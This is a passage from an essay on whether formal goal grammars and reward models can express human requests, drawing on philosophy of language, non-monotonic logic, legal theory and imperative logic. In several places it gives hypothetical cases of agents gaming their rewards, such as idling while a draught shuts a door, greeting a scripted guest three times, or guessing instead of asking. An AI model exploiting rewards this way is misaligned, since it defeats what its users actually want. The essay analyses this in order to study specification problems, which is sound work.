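| Cem | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Suppose three people agree that a room is tidy exactly when its floor and desk are both tidy. One objects only to the floor, another only to the desk, and the third to neither. A formula that joins the majority judgments of the floor and the desk with AND classifies the room as tidy, although two of the three people consider it untidy. Changing the formula to match the majority's verdict on the room would break the rule they all accept.

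Learned models face the same choice, but nobody has to make it openly. The Interactive Agents Team collected 5.1 million marks of progress or error on about 365,000 recorded episodes. On average, only 1.2 people marked each episode, so the data contain few direct disagreements. When training the reward model, the team ignored pairs of moments that had both positive and negative marks between them. The model assigns each moment t in an episode a utility U(t), and fits the probability that a person prefers a later moment to an earlier one as

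1 / (1 + e^−(U(later) − U(earlier))).

If 70% of people would count putting away the watch parts as progress and 30% as a mistake, and each episode has a single judge, the best-fitting difference in utility is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model then assigns a moderate reward to putting the parts away for everyone, including the 30%. The difference would be the same if all the judges were unsure and each called it progress seven times out of ten, so the model cannot distinguish strong disagreement from a shared mild preference.

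The obvious remedy is to define the word separately for each person, as *tidy-for-Ana* and *tidy-for-Ben*. This fits the definition of a request as what a particular person asks, and it removes the conflict because each formula only has to match one person's verdicts. If people differ mostly in how strict they are, a shared model with one adjustable threshold per person could learn a new person's standard from a few verdicts.

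But the speaker's standard isn't always the right one to use. When Ana says "Could you tidy the table before my mother comes?", she may well mean tidy enough for her mother. Ana's own standard may also shift. McDowell points out that describing a case well, or reminding someone what the word is for, can sometimes change how they see it. Ben might persuade Ana that parts laid out in order are tidy after all, and then whoever defines *tidy-for-Ana* has to specify whether to use her standard from before or after the conversation.

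Indexing works even less well for "fair". Suppose two parents tell a robot to share out the sweets fairly. One thinks the children should get equal shares, and the other thinks the child who washed up should get more. If each parent meant *fair-for-me* by "fair", both could be right and they would have nothing to argue about. But they evidently think they disagree about the same thing, which is what a fair division would be, and each can wonder whether they are the one who is mistaken. A robot that follows *fair-for-the-speaker* will do what one parent approves of, which may be the most anyone can expect of it. But that parent asked for a fair division, and she could later agree that she didn't get one.

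## Context, unstated conditions and exceptions

Tying the meaning of "fair" to the speaker distorts it, but some words do depend on the speaker for their meaning. "Bring it to me" requires bringing it to Ana when Ana says it and to Ben when Ben says it, yet the two don't disagree. In the 1970s the philosopher David Kaplan developed a theory of such words, which include "I", "here", "now" and "this".

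### Words that take their reference from context

Kaplan gave each of these words two layers of meaning. Its character is a rule that all competent speakers share, such as that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. On a particular occasion, the rule yields a content, such as Ana. The content then combines with the rest of the sentence to make something true or false:

character(context) = content

content(circumstances) = true or false

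Working out what "here" refers to has to stay separate from evaluating the formula over time. Suppose Ana says "Leave the parcel here" in the hall and then walks to the kitchen. "Here" means where she stood when she spoke, so the program should look up her position once, at that moment, and write it into the formula. If it recomputed near(parcel, speaker) at every time step, the robot would have to follow her round the flat with the parcel. For "Stay near me", the program should keep tracking Ana's position, because the robot has to stay near her as she moves.

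XLand already has a word of this kind in "me", and a grammar could have many more. The designer writes a template with empty slots, and a program fills them from a record of the context:

| Words | What the program has to record | What goes into the slot |
|---|---|---|
| "to me" | Who is speaking | That person, wherever she goes |
| "here" | Where she was when she spoke | That place |
| "this one" | What she was pointing at | That object |
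| "the other cup" | Which cups are present, and which one she mentioned last | The remaining cup, if there is only one |
| "same as last time" | What happened on earlier occasions | The earlier arrangement |

Once the slots are filled, the result is an ordinary formula that the program can check like any other. So a formal language can express requests that use these words, provided the record contains the information the rule needs.

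The last row is less straightforward than the others because the record shows only what happened last time, and the speaker's interests determine which parts of it she wants again. Suppose the record shows that last Sunday the robot laid four places with soup plates at one o'clock, and this Sunday there are six guests and no soup. "Same as last time" presumably means one place per guest and the same tablecloth, but not soup plates.

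A gesture can also mislead about what a speaker means. Kaplan imagined pointing behind himself, without looking, at the spot where a picture of Rudolf Carnap had long hung, and calling it a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Unknown to him, somebody had replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president. Kaplan at first held that he had spoken about Agnew's picture, because he was pointing at it. He later came to think that the speaker's intention to direct attention at something fixes the reference, and that the gesture only makes this intention public. If he had been moving house and had said "Pack that one", a program that followed the line of his finger would have packed the picture of Agnew when he wanted the one of Carnap.

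### The object next to the magenta table

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, by the Interactive Agents Group, describes a game in which the second player lifted a blue keyboard when the first had probably meant a red aeroplane. Both objects were next to a magenta table, and no one was pointing. The paper gives enough detail to try out some rules for deciding which object was meant.

A rule that "the object" means whatever the speaker is looking at would pick the aeroplane. That rule would often fail in other games, because the players who gave instructions could walk round the room first and then ask for something they had seen a moment ago. A rule that picks the object closest to the table would make the choice depend on a few centimetres. If "the" requires exactly one fitting object, the instruction referred to nothing, and lifting the keyboard or the aeroplane could not fulfil it.

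By counting the exchange as a success, the researchers in effect used the formula

for some x, next_to(x, magenta table) AND lifted(x)

which is true of either object. That may even be what the first player wanted. The game had prompted this player to ask the other one to lift something, and someone with that assignment might not care what goes up in the air. A parent with a child crying for the aeroplane would care a great deal.

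The words, the positions of the objects and the direction of the speaker's gaze could be the same for the indifferent player and the parent. If so, by the indistinguishability test, no formula about those facts can give the right verdict for both. More context sometimes helps, such as audible crying, but no general rule identifies the object the speaker has in mind from the visible scene. A person in the second player's position could ask "Which one?" in the game's chat.

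### What nobody thinks to mention

Even when every word has a clear reference, a request leaves most of its conditions unsaid. In *Literal meaning*, Searle (1978) imagines ordering a hamburger in a restaurant, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard but not much relish. The waiter brings exactly that, sealed inside a block of plastic that takes a jackhammer to open. In another version, the hamburger is a mile wide. Searle is inclined to say that neither hamburger fulfills his order, though he didn't exclude plastic or set a maximum width.

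He uses the example to argue that sentences have no literal meaning without a background of assumptions. Other philosophers reply that the sentence has a literal meaning whatever the background, and that the assumptions belong to the speaker's use of it. This dispute matters less for requests, because both sides can agree that the customer hasn't got what he asked for.

The example supports an argument that nobody could list such conditions in advance:

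1. Whether someone has fulfilled a request depends partly on conditions that the requester never mentioned.
2. However many of these conditions she adds, one can describe an outcome that meets all of them and still isn't what she asked for.
3. She has to put each added condition into words, and applying those words depends on further conditions that she hasn't mentioned.
4. So no list she writes in advance is complete.

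The first premise is hard to deny. The second can be defended by showing that short conditions for filling an order correctly also fail. "The customer can eat it at his table with his hands" excludes a plastic hamburger, a mile-wide one and delivery to his house. But a hamburger that the cook has dropped on the floor meets this condition, and a photographer who orders one for an advertisement may not want to eat it at all. This is a better defence than the common one, that there are endlessly many ways to get an order wrong, because a short condition can exclude endlessly many things, as "more than five" excludes infinitely many numbers.

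For the third premise, suppose the customer adds "and not encased in anything". A bun more or less encases a hamburger, and so does a takeaway box. A waiter knows that these don't count, but only because he knows what people want from a hamburger. In a goal grammar, the regress stops because the predicate encased(hamburger) runs a program, which returns an answer for the bun as well as for the plastic. That answer may be wrong, and if it is, the mismatch between the formula and the request comes from the program instead of from the customer's words.

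The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. The argument establishes that, in a world where unforeseen things can happen, the author of a list of conditions can't know that it is finished. It doesn't establish that any single condition must be missing from every list. Once somebody has thought of the plastic, it is easy to exclude, and in a simulated kitchen that cannot produce plastic blocks, nobody needs to exclude it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had called a related feature of words "open texture". As Margalit summarises his view in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because we cannot envisage every such situation. A stronger logic doesn't remove this limit, because it doesn't improve anyone's foresight.

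### Reasoning with "unless"

A stronger logic might still help an agent to act sensibly on an unfinished list. Since 1960, the computer scientist John McCarthy had wanted to build a program with common sense, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and deduce what to do. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* opens with the main obstacle, which he called the qualification problem. A boat will carry you across a river if it has oars, the oars aren't broken, the boat doesn't leak, and so on. If the program had to prove all this before concluding that the boat would work, it would never act.

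McCarthy's section *Missionaries and Cannibals* uses a well-known puzzle to show the problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. A listener suggests walking upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If you then exclude bridges, the listener asks about helicopters. McCarthy's remedy is a formal way of jumping to the conclusion that the only relevant things are those one has reason to believe exist.

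In a later version, McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, does this by assuming that as little as possible is abnormal. Suppose the household robot has two rules for clearing the table:

cup(x) AND on_table(x) AND NOT ab(x) → put_away(x)

glued(x) → ab(x)

ab(x) means that x is abnormal, and put_away(x) means that the robot should put x away. A cup with a freshly glued handle is abnormal by the second rule. Two cups, *a* and *b*, are on the table. The robot knows that someone has just glued *b*, and it has no information about glue on *a*.

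Ordinary logic gives the robot no instruction about *a*, because nothing it knows rules out that *a* is abnormal. Circumscription adds an assumption. Let A(ab) stand for everything the robot knows, including both rules. The robot then assumes

A(ab), and A(p) is false for every set p that is strictly smaller than ab,

where "smaller" means that p contains only some of the things in ab. In making the comparison, the robot also lets its open questions, such as whether *a* has glue on it, come out either way. Cup *b* has to be abnormal, because it is glued. Cup *a* doesn't have to be, so the smallest possible set of abnormal things contains only *b*, and put_away(a) follows. Nothing follows about putting *b* away, so the robot can leave it to dry. If the robot then notices glue on *a* as well, the smallest set contains both cups and it no longer concludes that it should put *a* away. In ordinary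 logic, learning something new never removes a conclusion. Here it does, which is why logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic and its conclusions defeasible: they hold by default, until some circumstance overrides them.

Raymond Reiter's default logic, also from 1980, reaches the same result without the predicate *ab*. It adds special rules of inference, such as

cup(x) AND on_table(x) : put_away(x) / put_away(x)

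Under this default, the robot may conclude put_away(x) if x is a cup on the table and put_away(x) is consistent with what the robot has already concluded. If we add the rule glued(x) → NOT put_away(x), the default still applies to *a* but is blocked for *b*, which is glued.

These logics let the robot act without first proving that nothing is wrong, and they let the designer add an exception later without rewriting the rule. But someone still has to state that glue matters. Without the sentence about glue, the robot could see the wet handle, find nothing abnormal in it and put *b* away with the rest. McCarthy describes the conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones, and suggests that a cautious program might look for further facts before carrying out its plan.

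Defaults can also conflict. Suppose there is a second default, that guests' belongings stay where they are, and *a* belongs to a guest. The robot concludes that it should put *a* away if it applies the first default and the opposite if it applies the second, and applying either one blocks the other. Reiter's logic yields two consistent sets of conclusions, which he called extensions, with no basis for preferring either. The designer can rank the defaults, but has to ask someone whether guests' property matters more than a clear table.

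Defaults also don't let a finite yes/no grammar express anything new when the facts are complete. If the robot knows for every cup whether it is glued, then "put it away unless it is abnormal" gives the same results as "put it away if and only if it isn't glued", which needs only AND and NOT. Defaults change what an agent may conclude from partial knowledge and how much its designer has to write. The requester's actual exceptions still have to come from outside the logic.

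### Rules for human readers

Lawmakers face a version of the same limit, even though they write for people, who know far more than robots about things like buns and glue. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it's unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thinks a general word must have a core of settled cases, or people couldn't use it to communicate, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around that core. He writes that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars", so a judge has to decide the cases in the penumbra, which the rule doesn't settle.

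He also describes how a bad judge avoids this decision. She thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features, and treats them as the definition wherever the word occurs:

vehicle(x) = used_on_land(x) AND carries_people(x) AND self_propelled(x)

A programmer would naturally write the same thing in a goal grammar. The formula bans a motorised wheelchair and admits a horse and cart. It also gives "vehicle" the same meaning in every law. Hart mentions a statute against taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines, and a 1931 case in which a man had taken an aeroplane. Someone might reasonably keep aeroplanes out of the park and still doubt that this statute covers them.

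The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with the case of a truck from the Second World War that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. In ordinary speech the truck, "in perfect working order", is certainly a vehicle, but Fuller asks whether it belongs to the core or the penumbra. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) explains that Fuller had little objection to the idea of a penumbra. He rejected the idea that language alone settles the core, because he thought that even there one has to consult the rule's purpose. On Hart's view, then, a formula could safely cover ordinary cars, but on Fuller's even "no cars" is only a default, and the memorial is an exception that the rule's author didn't foresee.

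Showing people examples leaves the same difficulty. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, one father tells his son before church that every man and boy must take off his hat. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son to do as he does. The second boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or where he puts the hat afterwards. Hart compares the first method to legislation and the second to precedent, and thinks both leave doubtful cases.

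### How people apply a rule

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether people go by the text of a rule or by its purpose. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run about and barked, in order to spare the customers such nuisances. Each volunteer then judged four of eight cases, including these:

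| What the customer brought | Broke the rule | "Was it a dog?" (1 to 7) | "Did it bother other customers?" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog in a handbag | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Stuffed dog | 44% | 4.99 | 3.09 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

Ratings of both text and purpose predicted the verdicts, but the guide dog was an exception. The volunteers considered it at least as much a dog as the quiet one in the handbag, and about equally unlikely to bother anyone. Yet 90% thought the quiet dog broke the rule, and only 48% thought the guide dog did. Something else must explain the difference, most likely that the owner of a guide dog needs it. Neither the restaurant's rule nor its stated purpose mentioned need, so even a formula that combined the two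 would treat the dogs alike.

In the second study, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, one of which banned vehicles from a park. When an act broke the text of a rule but didn't harm its purpose, such as wearing brand-new shoes in a house where the owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean, the estimated chance that someone called it a violation was 62%. When an act complied with the text but defeated the purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet, the chance was 22%. People with legal training showed the same pattern. The park rule was the one exception, probably because the volunteers didn't consider the toy car in the story a car.

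These were clear cases, and the volunteers answered questions about text and purpose alongside the one about the rule, so the result is weaker support for formulas, which are all text, than it appears. For the third study, Struchiner and colleagues wrote 24 borderline cases and asked each volunteer only one kind of question. In one case, a law forbids sending text messages while driving, and a driver causes a crash while dictating a message to his phone. Across the cases, verdicts on whether someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with other people's judgements of the text (0.55) as with their judgements of how blameworthy the act was (0.61). A final experiment found that blame mattered more when people judged spontaneously, and the text mattered more when the set-up encouraged analysis. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, likewise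 found that people may hold someone culpable who hasn't technically broken the law.

A sign in a restaurant addresses strangers, who benefit from being able to predict what it allows, so they have a reason to respect its wording. A housemate who is asked to do something can check what the speaker wants, and has less excuse for following only the literal wording. These experiments therefore probably understate how much a request's purpose matters, though none of them tested requests.

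### Satisfying a want and being satisfactory

In the 1960s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic that explains why plans are so vulnerable to unstated conditions. Ordinary deduction moves from premises to what they guarantee, so "The robot posted the letter" implies "The robot posted the letter or burned it". If requests worked the same way, "Post the letter" would imply "Post the letter or burn it", and the robot could comply by burning the letter. Kenny's logic instead starts from what someone wants and looks for a plan that guarantees it. If someone wants the letter either posted or delivered by hand, posting it is enough.

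A plan is satisfactory, relative to a set of wants, if carrying it out guarantees all of them:

plan → (want₁ AND want₂ AND … AND wantₙ)

A plan that satisfies some of a person's wants may no longer be satisfactory when another want is added. If a speaker tells a robot that she wants the table clear, the robot could satisfy that want by sweeping everything into a rubbish bag. This plan is unsatisfactory if she also wants to keep her plates. Stacking the plates in the sink would satisfy both wants, but it would be unsatisfactory if she is about to wash the baby there. Inferences to a plan are therefore defeasible, even though each step is strictly logical, because the initial list of wants may be incomplete. Kenny saw that to make these inferences secure, one would have to state everything the person wants from the situation.

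This suggests a shorter way to handle exceptions, which is to state each one once as a standing want. The wish to keep the plates whole applies to tidying, cooking and moving house. If 200 requests each have the same 30 exceptions, a designer would need 6,000 clauses to write them out separately, but only 30 standing wants to cover them all. But wants can conflict, and then no plan is satisfactory in Kenny's sense. If the mother is already on the stairs, the robot can be quick or quiet, but not both. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) sets a lower standard, that a plan should achieve at least some of the important ends and rule out as few of the others as possible. A program that applied this standard would need information about which ends are important, and people disagree about that and change their minds.

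Kenny's standard is also too high for deciding whether someone has fulfilled a request. When the hamburger arrives in plastic, the customer can fairly complain that this isn't what he ordered. But if the robot clears the table properly and wakes the baby with the clatter, the speaker will probably admit that it did what she asked, and still be annoyed. Some of her wants help determine what counts as clearing the table, and others are just things she cares about. None of these logics distinguishes the two kinds. Even if someone distinguished them correctly and found a formula that expressed her request exactly, the robot that woke the baby would still receive full reward under that formula.

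## Intent, other minds and delegated judgement

A robot can also earn full reward while ignoring a request. Suppose Ana asks it to shut the kitchen door. The robot stays where it is, and then a draught slams the door shut. If the reward depends only on whether the formula shut(door) is true, the robot earns all of it even though it didn't do what Ana asked.

### Getting the result and carrying out the request

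The philosopher Charles Hamblin drew this distinction in *Imperatives* (1987), and *A Formal Characterisation of Hamblin's Action-State Semantics* (Reed and Norman, 2007) formalises his theory. A command is extensionally satisfied if the outcome matches it, so "Shut the door!" is extensionally satisfied in every world where the door is shut. A command is wholeheartedly satisfied only if the addressee brings the outcome about by carrying it out. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) quotes some remarks that Hamblin thought would count against wholehearted satisfaction, such as "It only came about by accident" or a remark that the outcome would have come about anyway.

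Hamblin describes a world as a series of states connected by events. Some events are deeds, which particular agents perform, and the rest are happenings, such as draughts. A strategy assigns the addressee a deed for every way things might have gone so far. Let W(q) be the worlds in which she follows strategy q, and W(i) the worlds whose outcome matches command i. Then q is a strategy for i if

W(q) ⊆ W(i),

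which means that following q guarantees the outcome. The addressee wholeheartedly satisfies the command if, at every moment from then on, she has at least one such strategy and does a deed that it prescribes. She can leave details open, such as which hand to use.

Waiting in the kitchen is not a strategy for shutting the door, because in some worlds there is no draught. Pushing the door, and pushing it again if it swings open, is a better candidate. But in some worlds the door jams, so strictly speaking no strategy guarantees that it will shut. The definition is therefore usable only if we set far-fetched worlds aside. A robot that tries everything and fails also gets no credit under this definition, although Hamblin noted that we sometimes say such a failure wasn't the person's fault.

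A robot's behaviour may not reveal whether it has a strategy. Suppose Ana asks a robot to stay in the hall until she gets back, and it stays because she asked. On another evening she asks a different robot, which stays only because it is following the cat, and the cat sleeps in the hall until she returns. All positions and movements, including the cat's, are the same on both evenings. By the indistinguishability test, no formula about them can express the request to stay there wholeheartedly, even if the formula covers the whole evening. If the cat had got up, the first robot would have stayed in the hall and the second would have followed the cat.

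Training reduces this problem, because reinforcement learning maximises expected reward over many episodes. The cat will leave the hall in some of them, and a robot that follows it will then score badly. But an agent can still exploit anything that happens regularly. If somebody else always shuts the door, an idle robot gets as much reward as a helpful one. In XLand, the goal near(purple sphere, yellow cube) gives an agent the same reward whether it or another player moved the sphere.

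A designer with a simulator could run a second copy in which the robot does nothing, and reward the robot only for the difference between the two outcomes. The robot would then get no reward when a draught shuts the door. But it would also get no reward if it shut the door at 5:58, a draught would have shut it at 5:59, and the program compared the two copies at six. The door would be shut in both, even though the robot did what Ana asked. A predicate for the act itself, such as shuts(robot, door), handles both cases.

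How much it matters who acts depends on the request. Ana may not care who shuts the door, but if she tells her son to apologise to his sister, it is no use if his father does it for him. Norman and Reed's logic has separate operators for responsibility for a state of affairs and responsibility for an action. An employee responsible for submitting a report can get a colleague to submit it, following the legal principle that whoever acts through another acts himself. For an apology, the formula has to name the person who performs the action. XLand's hold(me, purple sphere) names the holder, but near(purple sphere, yellow cube) does not name who brings the objects together. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, includes the addressee in the content of every imperative by treating the conditions for realising it as a property of the addressee.

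Mastop (2005), in *What can you do?*, objects to reading imperatives as instructions to make a statement true. He argues that going home differs from making it the case that you go home. Similarly, one can make it the case that James has a cat, but no imperative directly commands that James have a cat. XLand's language contains only statements to make true, so a designer who wants a particular action has to describe it as a state.

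### When "or" offers a choice

XLand joins a goal's alternatives with OR and gives the same reward for any of them. In a request, "or" can also give the listener permission to choose between the alternatives. The standard example is the letter from the discussion of Kenny's logic. "Post the letter or burn it" is logically weaker than "Post the letter", but someone told only to post the letter may not burn it. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox, after the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, whose article *Imperatives and Logic* appeared in 1941 and again in 1944.

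*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which uses a form of logic programming to represent obligations, denies that Ross's paradox is a paradox. It argues that nobody can add "or burn it" without some basis for treating burning as a way to post a letter. That is a sensible rule for writing programs, but it doesn't explain why "Post the letter or burn it" sounds like it offers a choice when somebody says it. Ordinary judgement and standard logic differ clearly enough on this example that *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to test language models.

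Kaufmann (2016) explains in *Free choice is a form of dependence* that Ross himself saw that a logic of compliance follows the ordinary rules. If we ask only which outcomes comply, every outcome that complies with "post it" also complies with "post it or burn it". People's judgements about what follows from an instruction depend more on the ways of complying that it leaves open. A designer using a goal grammar therefore can't replace a goal with something that follows from it. An agent rewarded for posted(letter) OR burned(letter) may well burn the letter if the fire is closer than the postbox.

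Aloni and Ciardelli, in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, treat the offer of a choice as part of an instruction's meaning. They use a puzzle from Frank Veltman in which one doctor tells a patient, "Drink milk or apple juice", and another says, "Don't drink milk." The patient can comply with both by drinking juice, but the doctors disagree. Aloni and Ciardelli therefore treat an instruction as a constraint on the set of options open to the addressee. Every option in the set must comply with the instruction. If the instruction contains "or", the set must also include, for each alternative, an option that takes it without the other.

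Here "milk" and "juice" mean drinking only that one:

| Instruction | Sets of options that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "Drink milk or apple juice" | {milk, juice}, {milk, juice, both} |
| "Don't drink milk" | {juice}, {neither}, {juice, neither} |
| "Drink apple juice" | {juice}, {both}, {juice, both} |

The first two rows have no set in common, so the doctors contradict each other. The first and last rows also have no set in common, so "Drink apple juice" doesn't imply "Drink milk or apple juice", which avoids Ross's paradox.

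A goal formula corresponds to a set of outcomes, not a set of options. If somebody joins the two doctors' instructions with AND, the result is

(milk OR juice) AND NOT milk,

which is true whenever the patient drinks only juice. An agent with this goal would bring the juice, and nothing in the goal would indicate that the doctors disagree. A person might telephone one of them first. For a single request, though, the loss is small. "Bring me tea or coffee" is fulfilled by either drink, and an agent that earns the same for both is in practice free to choose. If the speaker doesn't want both, the designer can write (tea AND NOT coffee) OR (coffee AND NOT tea).

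The choice isn't always open. If Ana says "Bring me tea or coffee, whichever the doctor allowed", and the doctor allowed only tea, then coffee won't do. The formula has to be

(allowed(tea) AND brought(tea)) OR (allowed(coffee) AND brought(coffee)).

XLand's format can express this if the vocabulary includes what the doctor allowed. Kaufmann uses a similar example to argue that "or" in an imperative needn't offer a choice. Someone has written a letter congratulating a friend on a new relationship, and tells whoever finds it to post it or burn it, depending on whether the couple are still together. The condition can also be left unsaid, as in "Take the bus or the tram, I can't remember which." The speaker means whichever one goes to the right place, so the formula needs a predicate for where each one goes.

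Without such an addition, people usually think they are being offered a choice. In an example that Kaufmann takes from Aloni and Ciardelli, a mother tells her son to do his homework or help his father in the kitchen. He goes to the kitchen, where his father tells him to do his homework. The son can fairly object that his mother gave him a choice. If she had said "You have to do your homework or you have to help your father", the father could reply that she knew only one was required and had forgotten which.

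Kaufmann's explanation is that "or" always ties the alternatives to some difference in the facts. When the choice is free, the relevant fact is what the addressee prefers. We could then reuse the formula for the doctor's orders, replacing *allowed* with *preferred by the robot*. An XLand agent has no preference of this kind beyond its reward, so it will tend to bring whichever drink is quicker to fetch. If Ana says "Give my mother tea or coffee", a considerate person would let the mother decide, although the sentence doesn't mention her preferences.

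### "It's cold in here"

Some requests don't mention any action. Ana is sitting on the sofa, the window is open, and the robot is next to it. She says, "It's cold in here." On an account that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, a listener can work out what she wants by assuming that she had a reason to speak:

1. Ana has said that the room is cold.
2. The robot can feel this for itself, so she probably isn't just informing it.
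3. People who complain of the cold usually want to be warmer.
4. The window is open, and the robot could easily close it.
5. Ana can expect the robot to realise this, so she is probably asking it to close the window.

Each step after the first could be wrong. If Ana is inspecting a wine cellar, "It's cold in here" may be praise. If she has just opened the window to let out smoke, she may want a blanket. Even if she wants to be warmer, it isn't clear whether she is asking the robot to close the window or to warm the room by any convenient means. But once the robot has settled this, the goal is easy to write as either closed(window) or temperature(room) ≥ 20.

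We have to know what a request is before we can ask whether a formula expresses it. "It's cold in here" can make the same request as "Please close the window", in which case a formula that expresses one also expresses the other. If a robot fails to infer the request from the first sentence, I don't think the goal language's grammar is to blame. The program that translates sentences into goals needs improving. Norman and Reed's logic also starts after the request has been identified. It has one symbol for issuing an imperative, which can stand for a command, a request or an indirect way of making one.

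If a robot accepts only formulas, a person still has to infer the intended goal for it, and writing closed(window) may take longer than closing the window.

Indirectness can also be part of what the speaker wants. A host who tells a guest that it's getting late may want him to leave without feeling that she sent him away. The formula left(guest) omits how he feels about leaving, so it is also true if he leaves because the robot announced that she wants him to go. A designer can forbid announcements, but the guest might still reach that conclusion when the robot fetches his coat, because the missing condition is about what he thinks.

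### Surprise, understanding and feeling welcome

Suppose Ana asks the robot to make her guest feel welcome. On two evenings, it prepares physically identical rooms, each with a vase of lilies, and greets each guest in the same words. Both guests smile, thank it, and otherwise say and do exactly the same things. The first is delighted, but the second last saw lilies at her husband's funeral and spends the evening wishing she were at home. The robot has fulfilled Ana's request only on the first evening, so by the indistinguishability test, no formula about the rooms and the visible behaviour expresses that request.

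This holds even if what a guest feels depends on her brain. The two guests' brains would then differ, and a vocabulary that described brains in enough detail could separate the cases. But nobody knows how to write a program that does this for "feels welcome". A predicate for what happened at the funeral would separate these two guests without brain scans, though it wouldn't help with a guest who simply dislikes fuss.

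Whether a gift satisfies the request "Surprise me" depends on what the requester expects. A scarf may surprise Ana, but not if she found the receipt the day before. A formula for her request therefore has to mention her expectations as well as the gift. She can't avoid this by specifying the exact gift she wants, because then she would know what was coming.

"Help me understand" raises a different problem. Two pupils can give the same correct answers to twenty practice questions about fractions, although one has understood the method and the other has memorised the answers. A new question may reveal the difference. Understanding involves being able to answer questions that nobody has asked, so like the robot's ability to leave the cellar, it concerns what could happen as well as what does. The robot also hasn't helped if the pupil comes to understand the method by working it out on her own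 while the robot talks nonsense.

One reply is that logic already has operators for mental states. In the logics of belief that followed the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1962, B(Ana, p) is true if p holds in every situation compatible with what Ana believes. Suppose she is sure that her present is either a scarf or a book. Then she believes "a scarf or a book", but doesn't believe "a scarf". A teapot would fit none of the situations she considers possible, so one formula for surprising her is

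given(teapot) AND B(Ana, NOT given(teapot)).

A weaker version would only require that Ana didn't believe she would get the present, so a scarf would also count as a surprise. The logic can express this difference precisely, but the situations Ana considers possible must be supplied to it. As with *clear* and *tidy*, having the right operators doesn't provide a program for working out the facts they apply to.

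A simulator can supply those facts if the listener is a scripted character. Her beliefs can be a list that the program updates whenever she sees something. If she sees a cake in the cupboard and somebody moves it to the fridge while she is out, the list still has the cake in the cupboard, so she has a false belief. "Let her know where the cake is" can then be written as an exact formula. XLand has no belief list, but see(opponent, purple sphere) partly indicates what the other player could know. It fails if the other player looks at the sphere without noticing it, or works out where it is from something else.

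Feelings are harder to script sensibly. Suppose a simulated guest gets one point for each greeting, offer of a chair or cup of tea, and feels welcome once she has three points. An agent could then make her feel welcome by saying hello three times. The request "make her feel welcome" is expressible in this simulator because the programmer has decided in advance what it means, as with the white floor that marked the speaker's route.

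Asking the guest directly would use her own judgement. But a polite guest will say she felt welcome whether or not there were lilies, so a model trained on such answers may learn to predict what guests say out of politeness rather than how welcome they felt.

### Decisions left for later

Some requests leave part of their content to a later decision. Norman and Reed's logic includes a simple case, in which at least two members of a group of three should attend a meeting. Nobody has decided which two. Leaving aside who is responsible for what, the condition is

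(x goes AND y goes) OR (x goes AND z goes) OR (y goes AND z goes).

If x and z agree to go and z then falls ill, x and y have to go instead. The formula still gives the right result, because it lists every acceptable outcome in advance. So a request can be expressible even if its details are settled only afterwards, because a case is defined to include everything that happens after the request.

"Ask me if unsure" can work in the same way. Suppose Ana tells the robot to deal with a broken boiler and to ask her if it is unsure what to do. She could answer "repair it" or "replace it". Once the robot has asked, the rest of the request becomes

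(answered(repair) AND repaired(boiler)) OR (answered(replace) AND replaced(boiler)).

A reward machine can store Ana's answer and reward the matching action. But she might reply, "Get whatever my sister got, only quieter." Her answer is then a new request, and the formula would need a branch for every request she might make. The designer could write fulfilled(answer) instead, but this only renames the predicate *satisfied*. It refers correctly to her decision but gives the program no way to check whether the robot has complied with it.

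We can test whether a formula expresses a delegating request or merely defers it by imagining that the program has a complete record of what happened, including every decision. The formula expresses the request if the program can then reach the right verdict without consulting or predicting anyone's judgement. The boiler formula passes this test when "repair" and "replace" are the only answers, but fails when it uses fulfilled(answer).

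"Unsure" needs a rule too, such as asking whenever the robot's confidence is below 90%. Rewarding only the final result would give the robot a reason to guess. Suppose it gets a single point for choosing correctly, an answer from Ana takes ten seconds, and a wrong guess earns nothing. In XLand's time steps and with its discount factor, waiting reduces the value of the point to

0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47.

Tossing a coin to choose between repair and replacement is worth 0.5, so the robot would do better to toss the coin, which is not what Ana intended.

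Ana might say "Do what I would want" because she will be on a plane and unable to answer. The record may then contain no decision of hers. Everything she has said and done could be the same in two cases, even though she would have chosen the repair in one and the replacement in the other. No formula about that record can distinguish the two cases. A predicate would_want(Ana, repair) can distinguish them, but a program has to predict its value from what it knows about her. The predicate may not even have a value to predict. If Ana has never thought about boilers, she might choose the repair when the robot describes it as "saving 700 pounds" and the replacement when the robot describes the repair as "patching up the old one again".

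"Use your judgement" doesn't depend on what Ana would have decided. If she asks the robot to buy dinner and use its judgement, the record will show what it bought, and the formula

for some x, dinner(x) AND bought(x)

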